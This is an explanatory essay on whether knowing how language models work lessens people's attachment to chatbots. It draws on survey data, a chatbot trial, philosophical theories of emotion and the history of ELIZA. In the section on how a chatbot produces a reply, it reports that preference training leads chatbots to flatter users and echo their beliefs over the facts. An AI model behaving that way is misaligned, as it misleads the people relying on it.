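# Does understanding how language models work reduce emotional attachment to them?

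## What counts as understanding, attachment and overtrust

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots most people now use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use chatbots mostly to look things up or get work done. Some also confide in them and look to them for comfort, and a few come to think of them as friends or partners. Researchers who study these bonds worry mainly that people will come to need a chatbot to cope and that they will believe it when it is wrong.

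A common remedy is to teach people how the systems work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human and includes education among the responses. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers help users understand the limits of these tools. The idea is attractive partly because a school can fit a lesson on language models into an afternoon, and a company can add a line of text under the chat window for almost nothing. There is little excuse for omitting such measures if knowledge protects people, but if it doesn't, they do some harm, because parents and legislators may think the problem is solved, and users who know that "it only predicts words" may think themselves immune.

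Estimates of how many people this concerns depend heavily on what pollsters ask. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February used chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) covers a broader category and gives a higher figure. It found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, which can include asking for advice on important life issues and rehearsing awkward situations. A third of that group, or about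 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend. The highest figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). In most of those countries, the most common rating for the quality of the companionship was "medium". Use for companionship is therefore widespread among the young, but these polls measure how people use chatbots and what they call them, and a person can use a chatbot for company without becoming much attached to it.

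### How a chatbot produces a reply

The model receives the conversation so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | all tokens so far). After "I had a terrible day at", the token "work" gets a high probability and "giraffe" a tiny one. The software then picks a token, usually by a weighted draw that favours the likely ones, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. A reply of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which training gradually adjusts to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. Journalists shorten this to predicting "the most plausible next word", as in ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. The process doesn't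 retrieve a stored reply, although many chatbots can now search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues.

A model with only this training is poor at conversation. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers therefore train it further, first on example dialogues in which an assistant answers helpfully, then on judgments of which of two replies is better. People or other models make these judgments, and the training adjusts the model's settings to make the kind of reply they prefer more likely. People tend to prefer replies that are attentive and take their side, so the model produces more of these, even though this sometimes makes its replies less accurate. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier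 research in which chatbots mirrored the mood of users' messages and echoed users' beliefs rather than the facts. Developers can also set a chatbot's manner with a written instruction that the user never sees. Fang and colleagues used this method to make two voice versions of ChatGPT whose set-up differed only in the instruction. One instruction described the chatbot as "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other as "formal, composed, and efficient". A lesson that covers only next-word prediction leaves out the further training and hidden instructions that explain why the chatbot is so nice.

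### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowing how it works" can mean several things. The most basic is machine-status knowledge, which is knowing that one is talking to a machine. Anyone who opens the ChatGPT app on purpose presumably has it, and a label reading "you are talking to an AI" can provide only this kind of knowledge. Mechanism knowledge is knowing how the machine produces its output, as outlined in the two paragraphs above. Capacity knowledge is an informed view of which mental capacities the machine has or lacks.

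A person can have one kind of understanding without another. A child may know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing what the machine does. An engineer may know exactly what it does and still be unsure whether such a system could have feelings, because "it computes probabilities for tokens" describes a procedure and doesn't settle which capacities a system running it has. Psychologists who study mind perception, the way people ascribe mental capacities to things, often divide those capacities into agency (planning, self-control, communicating) and experience (feeling pain or pleasure, being conscious). Freire and colleagues stress that a person can credit a system with competence without crediting it with experience. Since experts disagree about some of these capacities, there are no agreed answers to mark people against, and "informed" has to mean that a person knows the considerations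 and can give reasons.

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a rough test of mechanism knowledge. The Searchlight Institute, an American policy organisation, asked people what a tool like ChatGPT is doing when it responds to a question. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it is guessing which words should come next based on learned patterns. Another 45% thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it followed a prewritten script. Random guessing among those three answers would have done no worse. The database answer is the most worrying, though more for trust than for attachment, because somebody presumably put the answers in the database and may have checked them.

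A question like that is an objective test, since the researcher knows the answer and marks the response. Many studies instead use self-ratings, asking people how far they agree that they understand AI or can use it well. Self-ratings are quick and work across countries and products, but they measure confidence as well as knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot daily, likes it and believes in the database could still give themselves the top rating. Objective tests can also mislead, because a person can recognise the phrase about patterns and words without being able to say what follows from it. If "AI literacy" goes with less attachment in one study and more in another, the first thing to check is whether both studies measured the same thing.

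### Four outcomes

The possible effects of knowledge also need to be distinguished. Anthropomorphism is ascribing human characteristics, including a mind, to something that is not human. One form is the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot, in which people read understanding or feeling into a program's text. Researchers often measure anthropomorphism with items from the Godspeed questionnaire, originally made for robots, which ask people to rate a machine on scales such as "machinelike" to "humanlike" or "unconscious" to "conscious". The ratings reflect what people believe about the machine or how it strikes them, which may not be the same.

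Emotional attachment is a felt bond that shows in closeness, seeking comfort from the chatbot and distress at losing it. Chandra and colleagues measured it directly with the item "I feel attached to", followed by the chatbot's name, with five levels of agreement. For five weeks in 2024, they had 89 people talk to a chatbot about personal and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment among the active users rose by about 33 percentage points. The researchers had suggested trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot as one activity, so some of this large increase may be people reporting that they had succeeded.

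Fan Yang and colleagues at Waseda University in Japan built a longer scale from attachment theory, the psychological theory of how people form bonds and draw security from them. In their study of 265 people, described in Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*, about 39% saw AI as a constant, dependable presence, and nearly three-quarters turned to it for advice. Seeking advice is weak evidence of attachment, since people also seek it from sources they aren't attached to, such as tax offices.

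Emotional dependence goes further than attachment. It means needing the chatbot to cope, and feeling distress or a loss of control when it is unavailable. A typical item from the scale Fang and colleagues used is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available," which most people would not say about something or someone they are attached to.

Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, and a questionnaire alone can't measure it. The closest item in the study by Chandra and colleagues is "I rely on AI for decisions and advice on important aspects of my life". It measures reliance, but whether that reliance is excessive depends on how good the advice is. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 39% of language-model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves.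 This figure reflects how users describe their own habits and doesn't show how often the answers were wrong. To measure overtrust, a researcher has to know when the system is wrong and count how often people follow it anyway.

Suppose a nurse talks to a chatbot on the bus home after every night shift. She is sure that it doesn't feel anything, and just as sure that she would miss it if it disappeared. These answers are compatible because the first is about the chatbot and the second is about her own feelings. She scores low on anthropomorphism, at least on whether the chatbot has experiences, and high on attachment. Her dependence may well be low, since she has a sister to ring, and so may her overtrust, since she would never take a drug dose from it without checking.

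If she then had a good lesson on language models, a researcher who measured only anthropomorphism would find nothing for the lesson to correct and might classify her as safe. A researcher who asked only whether she missed the chatbot might conclude that the lesson had failed, although it may have helped in other ways, such as making her more careful with the chatbot's legal advice. Her brother-in-law, by contrast, might feel nothing for the chatbot but file his taxes exactly as it tells him. A claim that understanding reduces attachment therefore needs evidence about attachment itself, not only about the other three.

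### Measuring dependence: the MIT and OpenAI trial

A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI shows how researchers measure dependence and how hard the results can be to interpret. They enrolled 2,539 US adults, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to talk to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life", or impersonal, such as one about how historical events shaped modern technology.

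To measure emotional dependence, the researchers took five statements from a scale about dependence on other people and reworded them to refer to "the chatbot". Participants rated each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and their score was the average of the five ratings. The mean score after the first week was 1.45, so most people disagreed with most of the statements. The trial also tracked loneliness, contact with other people, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that crowds out sleep, work or other interests.

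In March 2025, the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that people in the two voice groups ended up less dependent than people in the text group. The revised version found no significant effect of any condition on any of the four outcomes. The revised result is easier to believe, because the regressions behind the early one list 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people. This suggests that they counted each participant about five times, which would make small differences look more certain than they were. A second analysis in the first version accounted for repeated measurements and found no significant difference between the groups.

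A link with time spent using the chatbot remained. People who chose to use it more, whatever their group, were lonelier and more dependent at the end, with less contact with others and more problematic use. The link is small. One standard deviation more of daily use was associated with a dependence score 0.03 to 0.11 points higher on the five-point scale, depending on the statistical model. Use was also light, at 5.3 minutes a day on average and under 28 for the heaviest user.

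The link also doesn't establish that use causes dependence. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, object that the researchers never assigned people an amount of use, so those already in distress may have talked more. Fang and colleagues did adjust for each person's starting scores, which partly answers this objection, but the adjustment cannot account for someone whose life got worse in week two and who then turned to the chatbot. Causation may run both ways. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots, and that use seemed to make them lonelier.

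An exploratory analysis of the trial, reported in the first version, compared more than forty characteristics, including beliefs about the chatbot, with the final scores. People who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend, or felt that it shared their emotions were more dependent at the end. Ratings of how human or how conscious it seemed had no statistically significant link with dependence. Our nurse would fit this pattern quite well. However, including so many overlapping questions in one model could easily hide a real connection, and could also produce a few spurious ones.

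One of the forty was self-rated AI literacy, and participants who rated theirs higher ended the study more dependent on the chatbot. The effect is small and the score may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI, so this doesn't show that knowledge makes people dependent. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if teaching people how language models work reduced dependence. Fang and colleagues criticize current teaching about AI for dealing mostly with technical concepts, and they want it to also cover the psychological and social side of using a chatbot.

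## Why knowledge might or might not change feelings

People who recommend teaching as a protection against attachment rarely spell out why it should work. Their reasoning seems to need three premises:

1. People become attached to a chatbot because they believe that someone is there who understands them or cares about them.
2. Learning how language models work removes this belief.
3. When the belief goes, the attachment that rested on it weakens.

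The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, and for some people they probably are. A man might write every evening for a month to a woman he met on a dating site, then learn that a chatbot wrote her messages. He believed he was writing to a person, and losing that belief would probably destroy his feelings too. He had lacked machine-status knowledge, which someone who downloads a companion chatbot on purpose already has. Learning how the chatbot works could change that user's feelings only by adding mechanism knowledge or capacity knowledge, and all three premises are harder to defend in that case.

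### Attachment without belief

When Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, readers sent him angry letters. Most of them presumably knew that Holmes was invented, but they missed him anyway. Philosophers call the puzzle behind such reactions the paradox of fiction. It has three claims that each look true but can't all be true: readers feel real emotions about characters, people can feel real emotions only about things they believe exist, and readers don't believe the characters exist.

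Colin Radford, who started the modern debate in *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), concluded that emotions about fictional characters are natural but inconsistent with what readers believe. Kendall Walton, in *Fearing Fictions* (1978), denied that they are ordinary emotions. His example is a man who watches green slime ooze towards the camera in a horror film. The man's heart races, but he stays in his seat, so Walton says he is afraid only within a game of make-believe. Many later philosophers reject the claim that emotion requires belief. They hold that the vivid thought of a woman throwing herself under a train is enough to upset a reader who knows she never existed.

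None of these answers supports the premise that attachment rests on belief. If Radford is right, people can know that nobody is there and still feel as if somebody were, and admitting the inconsistency need not change the feeling. If Walton is right, a user's affection may be part of a game of make-believe, and players already know that it is a game. If a vivid thought is enough to cause the feeling, then the feeling never depended on believing that the model has a mind.

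Radford also gives an example in which knowledge does change feelings. A man in a bar tells you a harrowing story about his sister, and you are upset until he says he made it all up. Your distress then goes away, as we might expect the feelings of the man on the dating site to do. You had believed the story in the bar, but you knew the novel was fiction. The fiction debate therefore suggests that knowledge removes feelings that were based on a deception, and has much less effect on feelings that people formed when they already knew the truth.

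Unlike Anna Karenina, a chatbot exists, replies, and may bring up the job interview that a user mentioned last week. These differences make attachment without belief easier to understand. The conversation can help a user calm down and sleep, whatever she thinks about the chatbot. People also become attached to objects they have no false beliefs about, such as a childhood home, and can be miserable about selling it even though they know it has no feelings.

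A more modest version of the premise is easier to defend. Perhaps the bond depends on a smaller belief, such as that the chatbot's praise is informative. A man shows a chatbot the opening of his novel, and the chatbot calls it superb. If he then learns that developers train chatbots on people's preferences, and that people prefer praise, he has a reason to discount the compliment, whatever he thinks about machine consciousness. That reason comes from learning about training, since he could already have known that the chatbot predicts the next token and still been delighted by the compliment.

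### What an explanation can remove

A lesson on how language models work may not remove the belief that someone is there, partly because a teacher can't honestly claim that it settles whether the system has experiences. A neurologist could likewise explain a toothache as the firing of particular cells without the patient concluding that it had stopped hurting. Philosophers can agree on how language models work and still disagree about whether they could have experiences. Some think experience depends on how a system is organised, so a computer program could in principle have it. Others think it requires a living body, or some physical property that computer chips lack.

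Many users who believe that a chatbot has feelings believe it partly because of what the chatbot writes about itself. Knowing how language models work weakens this evidence. Developers train the models on text by people who do have feelings, so a model would produce sentences about loneliness or joy whether or not it felt either. Someone who understands this should put less weight on "I missed you", but it doesn't prove that the chatbot feels nothing. That question is still disputed, and a teacher who says that the training settles it is presenting one side as fact.

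The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives another reason to doubt that explaining how a system works will stop people from talking about it as if it had a mind. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, you work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. With the design stance, you assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without looking inside. With the intentional stance, you treat it as an agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and goals. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move from the state of its circuits, and following its program line by line would take far too long. A player who thinks "it wants my queen, and it has seen that my queen is undefended" will usually predict the move correctly.

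A person can switch between these stances however much they know about the machine. The programmer who wrote a chess program still plays against it by asking what it wants. The design stance helps predict that a chatbot will tend to agree with its user, because training favoured agreeable replies. To predict its reply to a particular question, it is usually quicker to think "it has assumed I mean the other Cambridge". Experts often talk this way. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes a meeting at which researchers presented a one-legged hopping robot to computer specialists. The researchers said that the robot could focus attention and accept punishment and reward, and that it even had a personality. Nobody at the meeting noticed that these terms came from human psychology.

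Dennett's stances therefore suggest that a lesson adds a new way of thinking about the chatbot without removing the old one. Researchers have since built a video experiment on the distinction between the stances. The distinction applies most clearly to reliance, because a user who adopts the design stance just before acting on a chatbot's legal advice may ask how the machine could have produced a false citation. It is much less informative about attachment, because the stances are strategies for predicting behaviour. A person can find it useful to say that a chatbot "thinks" something without supposing that it feels anything or caring whether it does.

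### Competing with loneliness

A psychological theory of anthropomorphism gives knowledge a larger role, but makes it compete with other influences. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people humanise things on some occasions and not on others. The first is elicited agent knowledge, meaning how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the thing in question. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what happens around us. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for contact with others.

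*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, points out that people form rich knowledge of themselves early in life and then use it by default to reason about less familiar things. A human shape, voice or gesture brings that knowledge to mind more strongly. A language model has no shape, but it writes fluent first-person prose, which until recently only people produced. A lesson on tokens and training explains the same behaviour in a new and abstract way, while people have practised the human explanation daily for decades. The lesson's effect would therefore probably fade quickly unless the learner keeps using it.

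Experiments suggest that the wish to predict how something will behave leads people to anthropomorphize it. In five studies, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that people anthropomorphized a nonhuman agent more when it was made to seem less predictable or when they had more to gain by mastering it. Brain imaging suggested that people were using processes similar to those they use when thinking about other people's minds. If unpredictability makes people see minds, an explanation that makes a machine predictable should make them less likely to see a mind in it.

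The usual explanation of how a language model works does not make it very predictable. A user who knows that the chatbot draws each token from a probability distribution still cannot predict what it will write about her divorce. She may find it stranger, because she now has to reconcile a simple description with a subtle reply. Lessons that let users make predictions they can check, such as "ask it the same question from the opposite side and it will probably agree with you again", should do more to satisfy their wish to understand.

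On this theory, lonely people have a motive to see a chatbot as human, and a lesson on how it works doesn't remove that motive because it doesn't give them company. Students who understand language models equally well might therefore show quite different changes in attachment. The changes would be smallest among those who most want someone to talk to, who are also the people the lesson is meant to protect. This prediction goes a little beyond the theory, which is about anthropomorphism. A lonely person could stop thinking of the chatbot as human and still look forward to talking to it.

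### Politeness to computers

Feelings don't always change when beliefs do. A woman may join a church choir out of faith, lose her faith, and keep singing for another twenty years because she has grown fond of the people and the music. Similarly, a lesson might convince someone that a language model has no mind without changing her feelings about it, contrary to the last premise of the argument. A theory from the 1990s goes further and holds that social responses to machines never depended on belief.

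Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University used the phrase "computers are social actors" to describe people's tendency to treat computers as they treat other people. Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. If a teacher asks you how good her lesson was, you will probably be kinder than if somebody else asks. A desktop computer presented students with twenty facts about American culture, then gave them a twelve-question test. It told every student that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same machine gave it higher ratings, as if they were being polite to it.

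The students all used computers daily, and many did some programming. Their experience was central to Nass's argument. He told a Stanford seminar in 1992 that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism", according to the abstract of *Computers Are Social Actors*. By 1996 he was using the word differently. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass define anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human, and they say that it is rare. They think people commonly behave socially towards machines while knowing that the behaviour makes no sense. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, describe people as applying social rules "mindlessly", a term they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, had been struck by similar behaviour in the 1960s.

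Reeves and Nass offer an evolutionary explanation. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved like a person was a person, so human brains developed quick responses that don't first check whether something is a person. They retell a story about a congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, comment on television violence. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and nobody laughed right away.

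According to Reeves and Nass, people can override these responses, but doing so takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy. Their example is a film-goer who repeats "it's only a movie" during a frightening scene. The reminder works, but it makes the plot hard to follow. Lessons about how chatbots work may have the same limitation. A user who reminds herself during every reply that a machine is predicting tokens might well feel less attached. But she opened the conversation for comfort at the end of a bad day, and she would get less out of it, so she has good reason to stop reminding herself.

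### A replication that failed

This theory is overstated in implying that lessons would be nearly useless against attachment. One sign of this is that people treat a conversation partner very differently depending on what they believe about it. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz asked 130 students to discuss by text which items would be most useful after a plane crash in the desert. They told some students that their partner was a computer program and the others that it was a student in another room, but everyone received replies from the same script. Students who thought they were writing to a person made an average of 11.9 remarks that were friendly, personal, hostile or otherwise aimed at the relationship, compared with 2.8 for those who thought they were writing to a program.

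Earlier experiments couldn't have revealed this gap. Shechtman and Horowitz point out that researchers usually took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one person with a computer, and showed that the result was similar. Such a study can show that a social rule carries over to machines, but it doesn't measure how much weaker the rule becomes. *One size fits all?* reports a more recent example of such a gap, in which people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans.

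Believing they were dealing with a machine made students in the desert study far less sociable, but it had no detectable effect on their ratings of expertise, which were about the same for the supposed program and the supposed person. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may therefore not reduce overtrust in its advice. The students' ratings were reasonable up to a point, because a machine can be reliable without anyone inside it, as a pocket calculator is when it does sums.

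The more recent challenge is to the politeness effect itself. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original script and test. In the 1994 study, two groups of ten students rated the computer 5.6 when it asked about itself and 4.5 when a different machine asked. Heyselaar's 132 participants rated it 5.7 in both groups. With that many participants, she had a four-in-five chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so she would almost certainly have detected one as large as the original but could have missed a small one.

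Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new. In the early 1990s even keen computer users mostly wrote documents and email, and a computer that commented on its own teaching was a novelty. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives this some support, since it finds the effect in people aged 43 to 51 but not in adults aged 18 to 29. Hours of use alone can't explain this difference, because a 47-year-old has probably spent more time at a computer than a 20-year-old. The difference may instead depend on whether people met talking machines early enough in life to find them ordinary.

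Another possible explanation is that the politeness effect was never as strong as it looked, since a large difference can arise by chance with ten people in a group. Heyselaar also suggests that modern participants may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite to both. Consistent with this, both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the polite group in 1994, but comparing Dutch students with Californian students three decades earlier is only a rough test.

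Even if novelty is the right explanation, it gives less reason to expect lessons to work than it may seem. In that case, the politeness faded because people grew up with computers, which is different from understanding them. The students of 1994, many of whom could program, were polite to the computer. Heyselaar's participants were not, and there is no evidence that they knew more about how it worked.

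People may keep responding socially to chatbots even if they no longer do so to desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for language models, because they are new and give off richer social cues. Novelty becomes a weaker reason every year, but the cues are certainly richer. The computer in the politeness experiment avoided even the word "I". In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in the ChatGPT replies they examined, including apologies, encouragement and sympathy.

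Evidence about repeated use is mixed. In a three-week study cited by Heyselaar, people found a chatbot less likeable and their exchanges with it less intimate each time they talked to it, but attachment rose in the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revision of the theory in which experienced users develop separate social scripts for machines. Such users might stop treating a chatbot like a person, for example by not saying "please" to it, without becoming less fond of it.

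### Habits and aliefs

The philosopher Tamar Gendler's account of automatic reactions fits these mixed results better than the idea of an unchangeable Stone Age reflex. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), she describes visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who trust the glass enough to step onto it but still tremble. Gendler says that they believe the walkway is safe but *alieve* that it is dangerous. An alief is an automatic bundle of an impression, a feeling and an urge to act, in this case roughly "long way down, frightening, get off". She also discusses experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle labelled as cyanide, even though they had put the label on the bottle themselves.

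The nurse on the night bus could be in the same state. She believes the chatbot feels nothing, but when it writes "that sounds like an awful shift", she has the impression of a sympathetic listener, feels comforted and wants to tell it more. According to Gendler, aliefs change through habit, whereas beliefs change in response to evidence. A window cleaner who works on skyscrapers has probably stopped trembling through practice, not by reading about the strength of the ropes.

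If she is right, a single lesson should change what people say about a chatbot almost at once, but change how they feel about it slowly, if at all. Practice might do more, such as repeatedly catching the chatbot in a mistake or noticing how it flatters everyone. But habit can also strengthen attachment, and one afternoon in a classroom probably won't outweigh a year of comforting conversations every night. The same idea could explain why young adults no longer spare the feelings of a desktop computer, since they have spent years using computers that don't reward politeness, whereas chatbots at least respond to it with more warmth.

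Some philosophers doubt that alief is a distinct state of mind and think Gendler's term covers a mixture of associations, emotions and habits. This criticism doesn't affect the predictions about teaching, which depend only on the habits. A more serious problem is that attachment can last for years, unlike a flinch, which is over in a second. People who arrange their evenings around a chatbot and pay a monthly fee for it are making plans, which are hard to explain entirely as an automatic response. Some of them may have decided that the conversations are good for them. A lesson about tokens gives them no reason to change their minds unless it also shows that they were wrong about the benefits.

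### What each theory predicts

Most of this work predates modern chatbots, so the predictions below extrapolate from it. They concern an adult who already knows the chatbot is a machine and then gets a good lesson on how it works.

| Theory | Belief that someone is there | Feeling towards the chatbot | Reliance on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for protection | Falls | Falls with the belief | Falls, if the user trusted it because it seemed to understand |
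| Paradox of fiction | Often absent already | Persists, unless it grew out of a deception | Depends on beliefs about accuracy |
| Three-factor theory | Falls, but less in lonely people | Persists where loneliness drives it | Falls if the lesson helps the user predict errors |
| Computers are social actors | Rare already | Persists, except while the user makes an effort | Falls only while the user is alert |
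| Dennett's stances | May not change, since talk of beliefs and goals stays useful | No direct prediction | Falls when the user thinks about the design before acting |
| Alief | Falls quickly | Changes slowly, through habit | Falls with practice in checking |

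## ELIZA and the MIT robots

The oldest evidence about informed users comes from ELIZA, a program whose rules anyone could learn in an afternoon. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the 1960s. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and the same typewriter printed ELIZA's replies. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, rather than to invent a chatbot.

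*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) opens with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. Weizenbaum wrote that once someone describes a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He hoped his paper would do this to ELIZA. His view is an early version of the idea that knowing how a program works protects people from becoming attached to it, though his own users soon gave him reason to doubt this.

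### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, which was a list of keywords with rules attached to them. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them. Weizenbaum traces what happened when a user typed "You are very helpful":

1. The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in its list of keywords, where it found "you". Along the way it swapped "you" for "I", which turned the text into "I are very helpful".
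2. It then tried the patterns attached to that keyword, one after another. In these patterns, 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The pattern (0 I remind you of 0) didn't fit. The next one, (0 I are 0), did, and it cut the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
3. Each pattern came with templates for a reply. The program took the template "What makes you think I am 4", put the fourth part of the sentence in place of the number, and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful".

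The next time a sentence matched the same pattern, the program used the next template, "Does it please you to believe I am 4". After the fourth template, it returned to the first. The program did not use the meaning of "helpful", so it would have handled "You are very purple" the same way.

A few refinements made the replies more convincing. Some keywords outranked others, so "I know everybody laughed at me" triggered the rule for "everybody", and ELIZA asked whom in particular the user had in mind. If the program found no keyword, it could print a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or go back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a young woman complains about her boyfriend and her father, and finally types just "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here.

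The program gave this reply, which resembles a therapist's insight, because "bullies" wasn't a keyword. It stored some sentences containing "my" to use when it found no keyword, and her earlier sentence about "my boyfriend" was one of them. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every other reply in the conversation depended only on the sentence just before it. Readers who found the conversation coherent had supplied the continuity themselves.

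The therapist's role helped them do so. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and she answers "Tell me about boats", you assume she has a reason for asking, not that she has never heard of boats. *Inventing ELIZA*, a 2026 book on the program's rediscovered source code, describes a far more sophisticated system than earlier accounts did, but the published rules are enough to explain the replies above. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 contained about fifty words.

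### Weizenbaum's secretary

In 1966, Weizenbaum mentioned only that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Because these people didn't know ELIZA was a machine, their reactions can't show how users who do know respond. His 1967 account of his secretary is more informative. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

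Weizenbaum told the story again in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and drew a stronger conclusion. He wrote that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. He now believed that a short exposure to it could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston 2024).

The secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine, but she may not have known how it worked. Watching somebody write a program for months doesn't teach you what the program does, and Weizenbaum doesn't mention explaining the rules to her in either account. His graduate students would be a better test of whether knowing how the program works reduces attachment. *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* reports that they knew the program couldn't understand anything, but still wanted to confide in it and be alone with it. However, this also comes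 from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, and it doesn't include how many students behaved like this or for how long.

It's also unclear what the secretary's request shows. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says that he was looking over her shoulder while she typed. Most people would want their boss to leave before they wrote about their private lives in a diary, even though they don't think the diary understands them. Richard Wallace, who wrote the later chatbot ALICE, told a version in which she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs of her conversations. If his version is accurate, she was worried about a person reading what she wrote.

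### How good the record is

Weizenbaum never studied his users systematically. He didn't publish a count of them, interview them or compare those who knew the rules with those who didn't, and there is no sign that anyone asked the secretary why she wanted to be alone. He wrote down her request within a few years at most, which makes the account more reliable. He began to write of delusion about a decade after the program, when he was campaigning against the use of computers as therapists and had fallen out with the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who favoured it. In 1967 he had concluded from the same incident only that the program was good at maintaining an illusion of understanding, and had called it "certainly fun".

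The details also changed as Weizenbaum retold the story. In the 1967 paper the secretary asks to use the program, but in the recording he calls her into his office and sits her down at the keyboard. The difference matters a little, because asking for a turn shows more interest than sitting down because an employer wants a demonstration.

A more serious problem is that users were instructed to play a role. In 1967 Weizenbaum explained that before their first conversation, people were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. The program's replies got much worse when they stepped out of it. Someone following these instructions would type intimate things whatever she believed about the machine, so doing so is poor evidence that she thought anything was listening. It isn't clear whether the secretary received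 the same instructions.

Berry and Ciston, who belong to a team studying ELIZA's history, have found further reasons for caution. Later writers often merge the secretary with the young woman in the sample conversation, although Weizenbaum never identified them as the same person. In a typescript from March 1965, the young woman hopes to get along with her father, but the published text changes this to her mother. Hand-edited records suggest that Weizenbaum tidied up the conversation and may have combined several. The team discussed whether the women were composites or an MIT joke. They accept that the secretary used the program, though, and in August 2024 they added that they were now fairly certain of her name.

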